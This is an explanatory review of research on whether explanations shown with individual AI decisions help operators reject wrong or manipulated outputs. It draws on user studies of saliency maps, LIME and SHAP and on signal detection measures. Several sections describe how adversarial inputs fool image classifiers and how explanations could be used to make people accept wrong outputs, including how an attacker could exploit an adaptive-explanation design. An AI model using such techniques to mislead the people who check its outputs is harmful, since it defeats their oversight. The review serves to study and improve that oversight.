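# Do explanations shown with each AI decision help operators reject manipulated outputs?

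## What the operator sees and how rejection is measured

A per-decision explanation is information that an AI system displays with a single output to show why it produced that output. Examples include a heatmap over an X-ray and a ranked list of the measurements that raised a patient's risk score. These displays come from explainable AI, a branch of machine learning research that developed because the most accurate models are often too complicated for people to read directly. One hope is that a frontline operator could look at the explanation, see that the reason is bad, and reject the output. A frontline operator is someone who accepts or rejects individual AI outputs at work, such as a clinician or a security analyst. Operators differ from overseers, who are responsible for how a deployed model behaves across many decisions.

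In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) reduced the operator's job to answering yes or no to whether an image classifier's label was correct. In one example, participants saw a photograph, the label "lorikeet" (a small parrot) and a confidence score, which is the classifier's estimate of how likely its label is to be right. Some participants also saw a heatmap of the pixels that had counted towards the label. The right answer was no, because the researchers had caused the classifier to mislabel the photograph by altering its pixels by amounts they judged too small to sway a viewer.

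Commercial products have similar displays. The US-approved chest X-ray software in *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* marks the suspicious area, names the abnormality and adds a heatmap with a likelihood between 1% and 100%, but the radiologist still decides whether to believe the result.

### How attribution explanations are made

Heatmaps and ranked lists are both attribution explanations, which score how much each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a measurement) contributed to the output. An attribution heatmap drawn over an input image is called a saliency map.

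The most common way to draw a saliency map is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016) for convolutional networks, the classic type of image classifier. These networks pass a picture through layers of filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a coarse grid, 14 cells by 14 in some of the networks they used, with high values wherever the filter's pattern appears. For a given label, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the label's score, which is how fast the score would rise if the value in each cell rose slightly. It averages the gradients over each grid to get one weight per filter, then multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the results. Finally, it sets negative totals to zero, so that only areas favouring the label remain, and stretches the map over the photograph. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*,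 reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found Grad-CAM in 57% of them. She also points out that all such maps show where in the picture the network found its evidence, but not how it used that evidence.

Grad-CAM needs access to the inside of the network, but perturbation methods only change the input and observe the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one such method, LIME. For a picture, LIME cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the model's outputs from which patches were present, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original. These weights are the explanation. For a patient's record, the same procedure gives a short list of symptoms. In the paper's illustration, sneezing and headache count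 towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The weighted sum imitates the model only for inputs close to the case being explained, and Ribeiro et al. warn that if the model behaves very irregularly even there, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between a model's average prediction and its current prediction among the features. The division rule comes from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values split a joint payoff among players. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each one shifts the expected prediction, and averages each feature's shifts over every possible order. If the model is a weighted sum and its features vary independently, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference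 between its value and its average value.

An invented risk score illustrates the rule. The score is 0.4 times heart rate, plus 8 times the blood lactate level, minus 0.2 times systolic blood pressure.

| Measurement | Weight | Average patient | This patient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 0.4 | 80 | 110 | +12 |
| Lactate (mmol/l) | 8 | 1.5 | 4.0 | +20 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | −0.2 | 120 | 130 | −2 |

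The average patient scores 20 and this patient scores 50. The three contributions account for the 30-point difference, and the clinician sees lactate at the top of the list. Suppose somebody typed a lactate of 4.0 where the laboratory had reported 1.4. With the correct value, the score would be 29.2. The list still accurately describes the model's arithmetic, since lactate did add 20 points, but it doesn't show that the lactate value is wrong. To find that out, the clinician has to check the laboratory report.

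### Other things on the screen

Example-based explanations show similar cases from the training data instead of scores. Nguyen and his co-authors showed some participants the three training photographs from the predicted class that were closest to the image in question. They measured closeness by the network's internal features. A participant looking at the supposed lorikeet would see three real lorikeets and could judge whether the bird in the image was one too.

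A confidence score gives no reason for a decision. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, the same X-ray software gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100. Studies often show everyone the score and add an explanation for only some participants, so that any difference between the groups comes from the explanation.

Generated rationales are a newer type of explanation, in which a language model justifies the output in ordinary prose. That prose doesn't have to reflect the computation behind the output, whereas SHAP's contributions must add up to the score. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people given long written explanations tended to believe whatever sounded plausible, without closely examining its accuracy or logic.

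### Three ways for an output to be wrong

An output can be wrong through ordinary error, when a model that works well on most cases fails on one that is unusual or has poor data. Examples include the mistyped lactate value and the natural adversarial image, an unaltered photograph that people find easy to identify but a classifier confidently gets wrong.

A systematically biased model repeatedly errs for the same reason. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. They also cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number happened to predict the diagnosis. A feature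 list has a good chance of exposing a fault like this, because it would include "patient ID" and any clinician would know that an ID number should not affect a diagnosis.

The third source is an attack. A manipulated output is one that an attacker has made wrong, through the input, the model or the explanation shown with it. Sometimes an attack leaves the same traces as an accident. For example, an intruder who changes 1.4 to 4.0 in the patient's record produces the same feature list as the typing error did. Attacks differ from accidents in which cases go wrong and how often, because an attacker picks cases where a wrong output benefits them and can repeat a trick that worked.

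An adversarial input is one altered on purpose so that the model gives a wrong output, often with high confidence. When the input is an image, the change can be invisible. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels one picture of a panda correctly but mislabels a second that looks identical to the human eye. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple arithmetic explanation of how this can happen.

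Suppose a classifier multiplies every number in a picture by a weight and adds up the results. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers. If every weight is either 0.01 or -0.01 and the attacker may move each number by 0.007, changing one number moves the score by only 0.00007. (In the network that Goodfellow and his co-authors attacked, 0.007 matched the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.) But the attacker raises every number that has a positive weight and lowers every number that has a negative one, so the changes add up and move the score by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.03. This is why a classifier can tolerate a good deal of random noise and still be fooled by a change that nobody can see.

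Goodfellow and colleagues altered small images of handwritten digits, allowing a much larger change that still left the digits readable. The error rate of a simple classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, and its average confidence in those wrong labels was 97.6%, so a confidence score offers little protection against this kind of attack.

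The attack works even though its arithmetic fits deep networks less well than its inventors believed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves like a weighted sum close to a given input. It found that the networks were strongly non-linear even for small changes to the input, and more so in the attacker's direction than in a random one.

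An operator who can see that an image shows a panda will reject any other label without help from a heatmap. Explanations are more useful when the operator cannot identify the right answer by looking, as with a faint shadow on a scan or two similar breeds of dog. The operator then has to rely on something other than the image, but the attacker may have manipulated that too. An explanation designed to make a person accept a wrong or unfair output is called an adversarial explanation.

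### Accepting, predicting and rating trust

Studies of explanations give participants one of three tasks, and results from one task carry over to the others less easily than one might expect.

In an accept-or-reject task, like the lorikeet question, the participant decides whether an output is right. In closely related tasks, the participant gives their own diagnosis or label after seeing the AI's, and agreement counts as acceptance. In a prediction task, the participant sees an input, usually with an explanation, and guesses what the AI will output or whether it will be right. In a rating task, the participant fills in a questionnaire about how much they trust the system.

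Prediction tasks test whether people understand the model, which is useful to know, particularly for developers and overseers. Operators, however, need to judge whether a particular output is right. A nurse may learn that a model outputs "flu" whenever a patient sneezes, and predict it perfectly, without knowing whether this patient has flu. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, warned against treating such tasks as substitutes for real decisions, and the studies that Müller collected support that warning. She separated tasks that directed attention to the AI, such as predicting its output or spotting its biases, from tasks that directed attention to the image, such as classifying it with the AI's help. Saliency maps mostly helped on cases the AI got wrong when people attended to the AI, but on cases it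 got right when they attended to the image. A reader who applied the AI-focused results to working operators would therefore wrongly conclude that saliency maps help them mostly when the AI is wrong.

Trust ratings measure rejection even less directly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or like it because it tends to agree with them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings on a scale of trust and belief correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether people had followed the right recommendations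 or the wrong ones.

### Counting rejections

Overreliance means accepting AI outputs that are wrong, and underreliance means rejecting outputs that are right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review by Fok and Weld, gives a common definition of appropriate reliance as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong, but notes that the literature has not settled on one definition. By that definition, someone who accepts every output of a system that is right 95% of the time relies on it appropriately 95% of the time, without having judged anything. Raees and Papangelis therefore prefer a stricter definition from earlier work, which requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference.

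The simple definition of overreliance also includes cases where the AI made no difference, such as a doctor who would have missed a fracture alone and agrees with an AI that misses it too. To separate these cases from ones where the AI changed the decision, 20 of the 22 experiments in the review had people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again.

The ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones is discrimination, as distinct from a general tendency to accept or reject. The usual way to measure it comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, and which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied to people who check AI outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, set it out for accepting advice. The hit rate is the share of right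 outputs that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. The result is a distance in standard deviations. At zero, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, a person cannot tell the two kinds of case apart at all. A second number, the response bias c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values. It is negative for people inclined to accept and positive for people inclined to reject.

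These numbers matter because accuracy can improve while rejection gets worse. In an invented example, an operator handles 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong. Without explanations, the operator accepts 75% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. With explanations, those figures rise to 90% and 80%.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
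| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 8 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 68% | 76% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.46 | −1.06 |

Accuracy rises by eight points, but the operator stops half as many wrong outputs as before. Reporting accuracy alone would therefore make the explanations look successful. Discrimination (d′) barely changes, from 0.42 (0.67 − 0.25) to 0.44 (1.28 − 0.84), and nearly all the improvement in accuracy comes from a greater willingness to accept outputs. If d′ had stayed at 0.42 and only the bias had shifted, accuracy would still have reached about 76%. An operator who accepted every output without looking would have scored 80%.

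The gain from explanations also depends on the share of outputs that are wrong, w. Accuracy is 0.75 − 0.35w without explanations and 0.90 − 0.70w with them, so the operator does better without explanations once w exceeds 0.15/0.35, or about 43%. If every output in a batch is wrong, the operator rejects 40% of them without explanations and 20% with them. An attacker can arrange such a batch, even though a hospital whose model is right four times in five may never see one by accident.

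Even in the original mix, explanations do net harm if accepting a wrong output is more than three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, because they spare the operator 12 wrongful rejections but add 4 wrongful acceptances. Missed cancers and missed intrusions may well exceed that ratio. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule for the best threshold, which depends on the ratio of right cases to wrong ones, multiplied by a ratio of the harms and benefits of each decision. As errors become more common or more harmful to miss, a person should reject on weaker evidence, but explanations that make people more willing to accept outputs have the opposite effect.

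The low d′ in the example is realistic. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy and the checking of news headlines, in which the AI made ordinary errors. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.43. Their bias was the opposite of the invented operator's, because they tended to keep their first opinion, but they were about as poor at telling good advice from bad. The researchers found no clear overall pattern in discrimination or bias across 16 further conditions where the AI's advice came with an explanation.

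Experiments have produced a pattern close to the invented one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but they did not improve rejection of wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within what chance could produce.

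In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's errors were ordinary mistakes, not manipulated outputs, and d′ here measures how well participants detected themes, not how well they detected the AI's errors. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed between the groups, but response bias did. Compared with participants who had no AI, those who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present (c was 0.19 lower), and those who also saw an explanation with uncertainty cues needed even less (c was 0.34 lower). Participants who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold.

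## The view that explanations expose an AI's mistakes

People who favour per-decision explanations expect them to help operators tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, not just to make operators more willing to accept outputs. They argue that operators often know what good evidence looks like even when they don't know the right answer. Ribeiro and colleagues write that people usually have prior knowledge of the field, which they can use to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasoning behind it.

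The argument is strongest for shortcuts, which are features such as a patient ID number that happened to correlate with the right answer in the training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a hip fracture model that relied on the type of scanner. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that accuracy tests tend to miss such faults because the test data often contain the same shortcut as the training data. A heatmap can reveal the fault. If it covers a label in the corner of the X-ray and not the bone, even a radiologist who can't tell whether a faint line is a fracture has a good reason to ignore the output.

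For this to work, four things have to happen:

1. The explanation reflects what the model did.
2. The fault is visible in the explanation.
3. The operator notices it.
4. The operator rejects the output.

If each step succeeded in 80% of the cases that reached it, explanations would stop only about 41% of the wrong outputs that operators would otherwise accept. Explanations for correct outputs also have to look sound, or operators will start rejecting those outputs too.

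Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that an explanation only condenses information already present in the case and the AI's recommendation. A perfectly rational person who had both would act the same way without the explanation. Explanations can therefore help only because real people overlook some of that information.

### The wolf and husky study

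The best-known evidence comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels but no explanations. The classifier labelled eight correctly, but it labelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

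| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These large changes suggest that people can notice a fault when an explanation shows it clearly. But the students were judging a whole model over ten cases, which is an overseer's job. They didn't have to accept or reject individual outputs, and a student who rejected all ten labels because of the snow would have discarded eight correct ones. The study also had no control group, so some students may have spotted the snow only because they looked at the same pictures twice.

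The paper's other experiments also don't show whether explanations help real people judge individual predictions. In one, participants again chose between models, using explanations to compare two text classifiers. They usually picked the one that worked better on new web pages, even though it had scored lower in ordinary testing (88.6% against 94.0%). The only test of trust in individual predictions used simulated users. LIME beat three alternatives in that test, but the researchers had programmed the users to recognise every untrustworthy feature and act on it.

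Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the wolf and husky experiment with proper controls. Their 242 participants saw no explanations, heatmaps from one of six methods, or dummy heatmaps unrelated to the model. After every five examples, they predicted the classifier's labels for seven new images without explanations. By the third round, participants who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the labels correctly, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no explanations and 61.4% for those shown dummy maps.

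When Colin and colleagues switched to a standard image classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, none of the six methods helped people predict its labels. The researchers suspect this is because heatmaps show only where the evidence is, a limit Müller also points out. People can readily name snow, but a bright patch over a fox's ear doesn't tell them which ear shape the classifier associates with each species.

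Invisible attacks also seem hard for heatmaps to expose, because an attacker who changes every pixel slightly leaves no object to highlight. Folke and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues, ran more direct tests by showing people different kinds of adversarial images one at a time.

### Misleading and innocent-looking explanations

The snow result also holds only if the heatmap showed snow because the classifier used it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple text classifiers whose important features they already knew, and LIME found more than 90% of those features. Other attribution methods have failed a different test.

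In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the mark helped identify dogs. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in the third there were no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their score for ranking dogs above cats (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark did not help tell the animals apart.

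Clark and colleagues found that five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all the networks, including those that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave to that area, while the network's training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detecting filter. This casts doubt on a famous earlier result in which a heatmap appeared to expose a horse classifier's reliance on a photographer's watermark. An operator could see the same alarming heatmap over a sound output. Clark and colleagues did not test LIME or Grad-CAM, so their result doesn't overturn the wolf and husky findings.

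Even a faithful explanation can fail to reveal that an output is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which an image classifier labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. They argue that this explanation should increase trust in the classifier because it shows that the mistake was reasonable. That makes sense for a developer, but an operator deciding whether to accept the label "electric guitar" would have had a reason to accept a wrong output.

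An explanation can also leave out the feature that matters. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Participants who saw the most background detail, which was accurate but didn't reveal this rule, followed 89.3% of the wrong predictions, compared with 75.3% for the others.

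Noticing a mistake is harder still for people who don't know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some of them knew that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant signal. None of the three types of explanation, which included heatmaps, helped the people who didn't know this. Only one type helped the people who did. It scores how much the model depends on a concept the user has named in advance, and it worked only for visible signals.

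This was another rating of a whole model, but it is discouraging for operators, who are unlikely to know in advance what a new attack looks like. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives more reason to think some methods can reveal unknown shortcuts. But it scores the explanation methods, so people would still have to notice what the methods revealed.

### Which comparison isolates the explanation

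Studies of actual decisions can isolate the effect of explanations only if both groups use the same AI. If one group works without the AI, any difference could come from the AI's answers rather than from the explanations.

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, made both comparisons. Each participant judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and each group had 80 participants. The AI was a simple word-based classifier that was right 87% of the time, and its mistakes were ordinary errors, not the result of manipulation.

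| What participants saw with the review | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| AI's label | 61.9% |
| AI's label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| AI's label and a heatmap of the words | 72.5% |
| AI's label and a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap group gained 21.4 points over people who had no AI, but about half of that came from the label. Its gain over people who saw the label alone was 10.6 points, which is still substantial and is the best result for explanations in this section.

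But this result doesn't show that people caught the AI's mistakes, because accepting more outputs can raise accuracy by itself. The heatmap group followed 78.7% of the labels. Following the same share at random would have given an accuracy of 71.2%, only 1.3 points below the group's actual accuracy. The published figures imply that the group followed about 79% of the right labels and 74% of the wrong ones, so its d′, a measure of how well it told the two apart, was only about 0.2.

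Lai and Tan found that participants followed right labels more often than wrong ones in all five groups they examined, but the difference was statistically significant in only two: the group shown the accuracy statement and the group shown heatmaps that highlighted words at random. People followed the AI 73.4% of the time with random heatmaps and 78.7% with real ones, both higher than with the label alone. The real heatmaps therefore gave people something more than the impression that there were reasons behind the label, but mostly this made them agree with the AI more often.

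In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), Gomez, Smith and colleagues studied 121 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who treat patients remotely. Each diagnosed four cases with the Centor score, a standard checklist for estimating the chance of strep throat, and then four different cases with an AI. The AI presented its diagnosis with either figures on its overall performance, bars showing how much signs such as redness and pus had contributed to the diagnosis, or similar cases.

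Participants identified only 10% of the true strep cases with the checklist and 60–62% with the AI, depending on the group. But the checklist gave those patients an 11–17% chance of strep, whereas the AI classified them as positive. No group saw the AI's diagnosis alone. The closest was the group that also saw performance figures, which identified 62% of the strep cases, compared with 60% for the group that saw feature contributions.

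The study also couldn't test whether clinicians would accept bad advice (overreliance), because the AI was a mock-up that was right every time. It could only test whether they would accept good advice, so every disagreement with the AI was underreliance. Participants rejected 37% of its diagnoses when they saw feature contributions, 31% when they saw performance figures and 24% when they saw similar cases. Only the difference between feature contributions and similar cases was statistically significant.

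*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* compared the same AI with and without explanations and found no significant difference in how often people overrode wrong advice. Its data don't rule out a modest effect, since the odds of overriding could be anywhere from 31% lower to 20% higher with explanations.

### Whether people learn how a model behaves

Explanations might still help gradually, because an operator who has seen enough of them could learn how a model tends to behave and get better at spotting its later mistakes. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people learn this way, with 173 participants and the same kind of hotel reviews.

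Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For each review, they guessed whether the model would label it genuine or fake, then edited the text to lower the model's confidence in its label without changing what the review said about the stay. They could see the confidence change as they typed. During training, some participants also saw highlights on the words that influenced the model's label. Nobody saw highlights during the test, so any advantage there had to come from what people had learned.

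One model was a linear classifier, which adds up a fixed weight (a coefficient) for each word. The other was BERT, a neural network whose response to a word depends on the words around it. For BERT, some participants saw explanations of each review from LIME or from integrated gradients, another attribution method. Others saw the coefficients of a linear classifier that the researchers trained to predict BERT's labels on about 13,700 other reviews. Its labels matched BERT's 88.2% of the time. A final group saw those coefficients plus a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each label.

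| Model | Explanation during training | Fall in confidence in the test (points) | Labels flipped in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear | Its own coefficients | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT | Coefficients of the imitation | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT | Coefficients of the imitation and word lists | 23.6 | 31.6% |

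The linear model's coefficients produced a small gain of three points, which Arora and colleagues describe as significant, although the interval they report for it just includes zero. LIME and integrated gradients gave no lasting benefit. Only the imitation of BERT with word lists clearly helped, more than doubling the share of BERT's labels that people could flip. This is probably because people can reuse a list of words that usually matter, whereas LIME describes BERT's behaviour only around one review.

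Some explanations were more useful while they were on the screen, as they would be for a working operator. During training, people who saw integrated gradients flipped 23.6% of BERT's labels, compared with 15.0% for those without explanations. But judging a label is a different skill from flipping one, and no type of explanation made people significantly better at guessing the model's label for a new review. Every group guessed correctly only 53% to 61% of the time.

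The participants had learned how to attack the model, since a review edited to flip its label without changing its meaning is an adversarial input. That knowledge might help someone recognise a review an attacker had doctored in the same way, but the experiment didn't test this. The word lists that helped most also described BERT's behaviour across thousands of reviews rather than explaining individual decisions.

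## The view that explanations mostly make people agree more

In Lai and Tan's experiment, people followed the AI's labels more often when they saw highlighted words, even if the highlights were random. Some researchers think explanations usually have this effect because people take the presence of a reason as a sign that the AI is competent, so they accept more of its outputs, right and wrong alike. On this view, in signal detection terms, explanations change people's response bias but leave d′ (their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones) roughly unchanged.

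This view can also account for experiments in which explanations improve accuracy, since agreeing more often with an AI that outperforms its user tends to raise accuracy by itself. To test the view, researchers have to measure how often users accept right and wrong outputs separately. This view predicts that explanations increase acceptance of both, while the view that explanations expose mistakes predicts that users will reject more wrong outputs.

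### Why a reason might persuade people

Automation bias is a tendency to accept automated recommendations without examining them properly. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) describe it in terms of fast, effortless thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. They argue that people who make many similar, low-stakes decisions with little feedback tend to save effort. An explanation can prompt slow thinking by pointing to something the person overlooked. But it can also make slow thinking seem unnecessary, because a system that displays its reasoning seems competent.

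Explanations can also direct people to evidence that supports the AI's answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, give the example of a book review that an AI wrongly labelled positive. If the AI highlights only the most positive sentence, a reader may stop there and miss the negative ending. Showing the AI's answer first makes this more likely, because people rely heavily on the first information they receive (anchoring).

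A third mechanism is a weaker sense of responsibility. People who expect to defend a decision examine the evidence more carefully. Matschak and his co-authors suggest that an AI that gives reasons looks less like a tool and more like a colleague who made the decision. The person may then feel less responsible for the result and put less effort into checking it.

### Testing an AI no better than its users

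Bansal and colleagues noticed that earlier experiments had mostly used an AI that was far more accurate than the people it advised. In Lai and Tan's study, for example, even the best-performing group would have done better by copying every AI label. Bansal's team therefore chose questions that the AI and unaided people answered about equally well. People would then gain little by simply deferring to the AI, but those who caught its mistakes could do better than either the AI or people working alone.

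The experiments involved 1,626 online workers and three tasks. In two tasks, people judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 multiple-choice logic questions of the kind used in the US law school admission test. People saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The AI's mistakes were ordinary errors. In the review tasks, people learned after each review whether they had been right. They earned a few cents for each right answer and a bonus if they scored above 90%. The AI was right 84% of the time, so people could not earn the bonus by copying it.

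Each group had about 100 people. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. The rest saw the answer, the score and one of these explanations:

- **Single:** reasons for the AI's answer only.
- **Double:** reasons for the AI's answer and for the runner-up.
- **Adaptive:** reasons for the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and for both answers when it was low.

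For the reviews, LIME chose the words to highlight. An extra group saw adaptive explanations made from phrases that one of the researchers picked. For the law school questions, people wrote all the explanations because the researchers found no automated method that produced reasonable ones.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list the average accuracy of each group.

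| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People alone | 82% | 87.5% | 58% |
| Answer and confidence score | 89% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
| With single explanations | 88% | 92% | 68.5% |
| With double explanations | 87.5% | 91% | 68% |
| With adaptive explanations | 88% | 92% | 70% |
| With adaptive explanations from a person's phrases | 89.5% | 91% | – |

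Every group that had the AI's help was more accurate than both the AI alone and people working alone, so people were catching some of the AI's mistakes. But they were about as accurate with a confidence score as with explanations, and none of the explanations improved accuracy significantly more than the score did.

The results for right and wrong answers suggest that the explanations influenced people, even though the averages were similar. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, single explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. A review has only two possible labels, so for the reviews this means that people accepted more right outputs and more wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues report significance tests for overall accuracy but not for this split, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison in the table.

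The two changes can cancel out even if they differ greatly in size. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong about 8, so a rise of one percentage point in the acceptance of right labels offsets a fall of 5.25 points in the rejection of wrong ones.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw single explanations were 5% more accurate than those who saw only the confidence score. The researchers suggest this is because most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy for people to spot. Participants may have learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it fail on easy cases. One wrote that they had stopped taking its advice after two incorrect answers. If so, explanations are less persuasive when people can already see the answer for themselves, which is also when they need the least help.

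The researchers designed adaptive explanations to make people more sceptical when the AI was unsure. On low-confidence cases, people agreed with the AI less often when they saw reasons for both answers, but overall accuracy didn't improve. Seven of the AI's eight mistakes in each set of reviews were in the low-confidence half. An attacker could exploit this design, because adversarial inputs often produce wrong outputs with high confidence, and in those cases the display leaves out the evidence for the other answer.

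Participants' own accounts also suggest that few of them used explanations to look for mistakes. The researchers analysed 409 descriptions of how people had used the AI. In 138 of them, people mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 29 said the highlights helped them skim the text. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw adaptive explanations made from a person's phrases called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

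The participants were online workers doing short tasks that need no special training, so a radiologist or fraud analyst might behave differently. Still, the results show that an explanation can change which mistakes people make without changing their average accuracy.

### When agreement raises accuracy

In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several forms of explanation in a simulated radiology task and in a version of Coloured Trails, a board game researchers use to study decision-making. Explanations did not reduce the errors people made by relying too much on the system, and sometimes increased them. Yet people finished faster, often made more accurate decisions and did not find the work any harder or easier. A hospital that measured only speed and accuracy would therefore judge such explanations a success.

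In an experiment with 136 participants, people rather than an algorithm made the saliency maps, but even helpful maps still lowered performance when they supported a wrong answer. Better explanations may therefore not solve the problem, because a clear and sensible reason can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* has the clearest figures on how accuracy can rise while people get no better at judging advice. Its 240 participants, none of them professional car dealers or appraisers, judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1, a language model, advised them based on each car's photographs and specifications. The researchers selected the cars so that the model was right 75% of the time, and its mistakes were ordinary errors rather than manipulated outputs.

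One group saw only the overall advice. Another also saw the model's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications, with a written explanation for each conclusion and for the overall advice. Appropriate reliance, which here means making the right final decision, rose from 61.8% to 66.9%.

| | Overall advice only | With separate assessments and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
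| Wrong advice overridden | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right final decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
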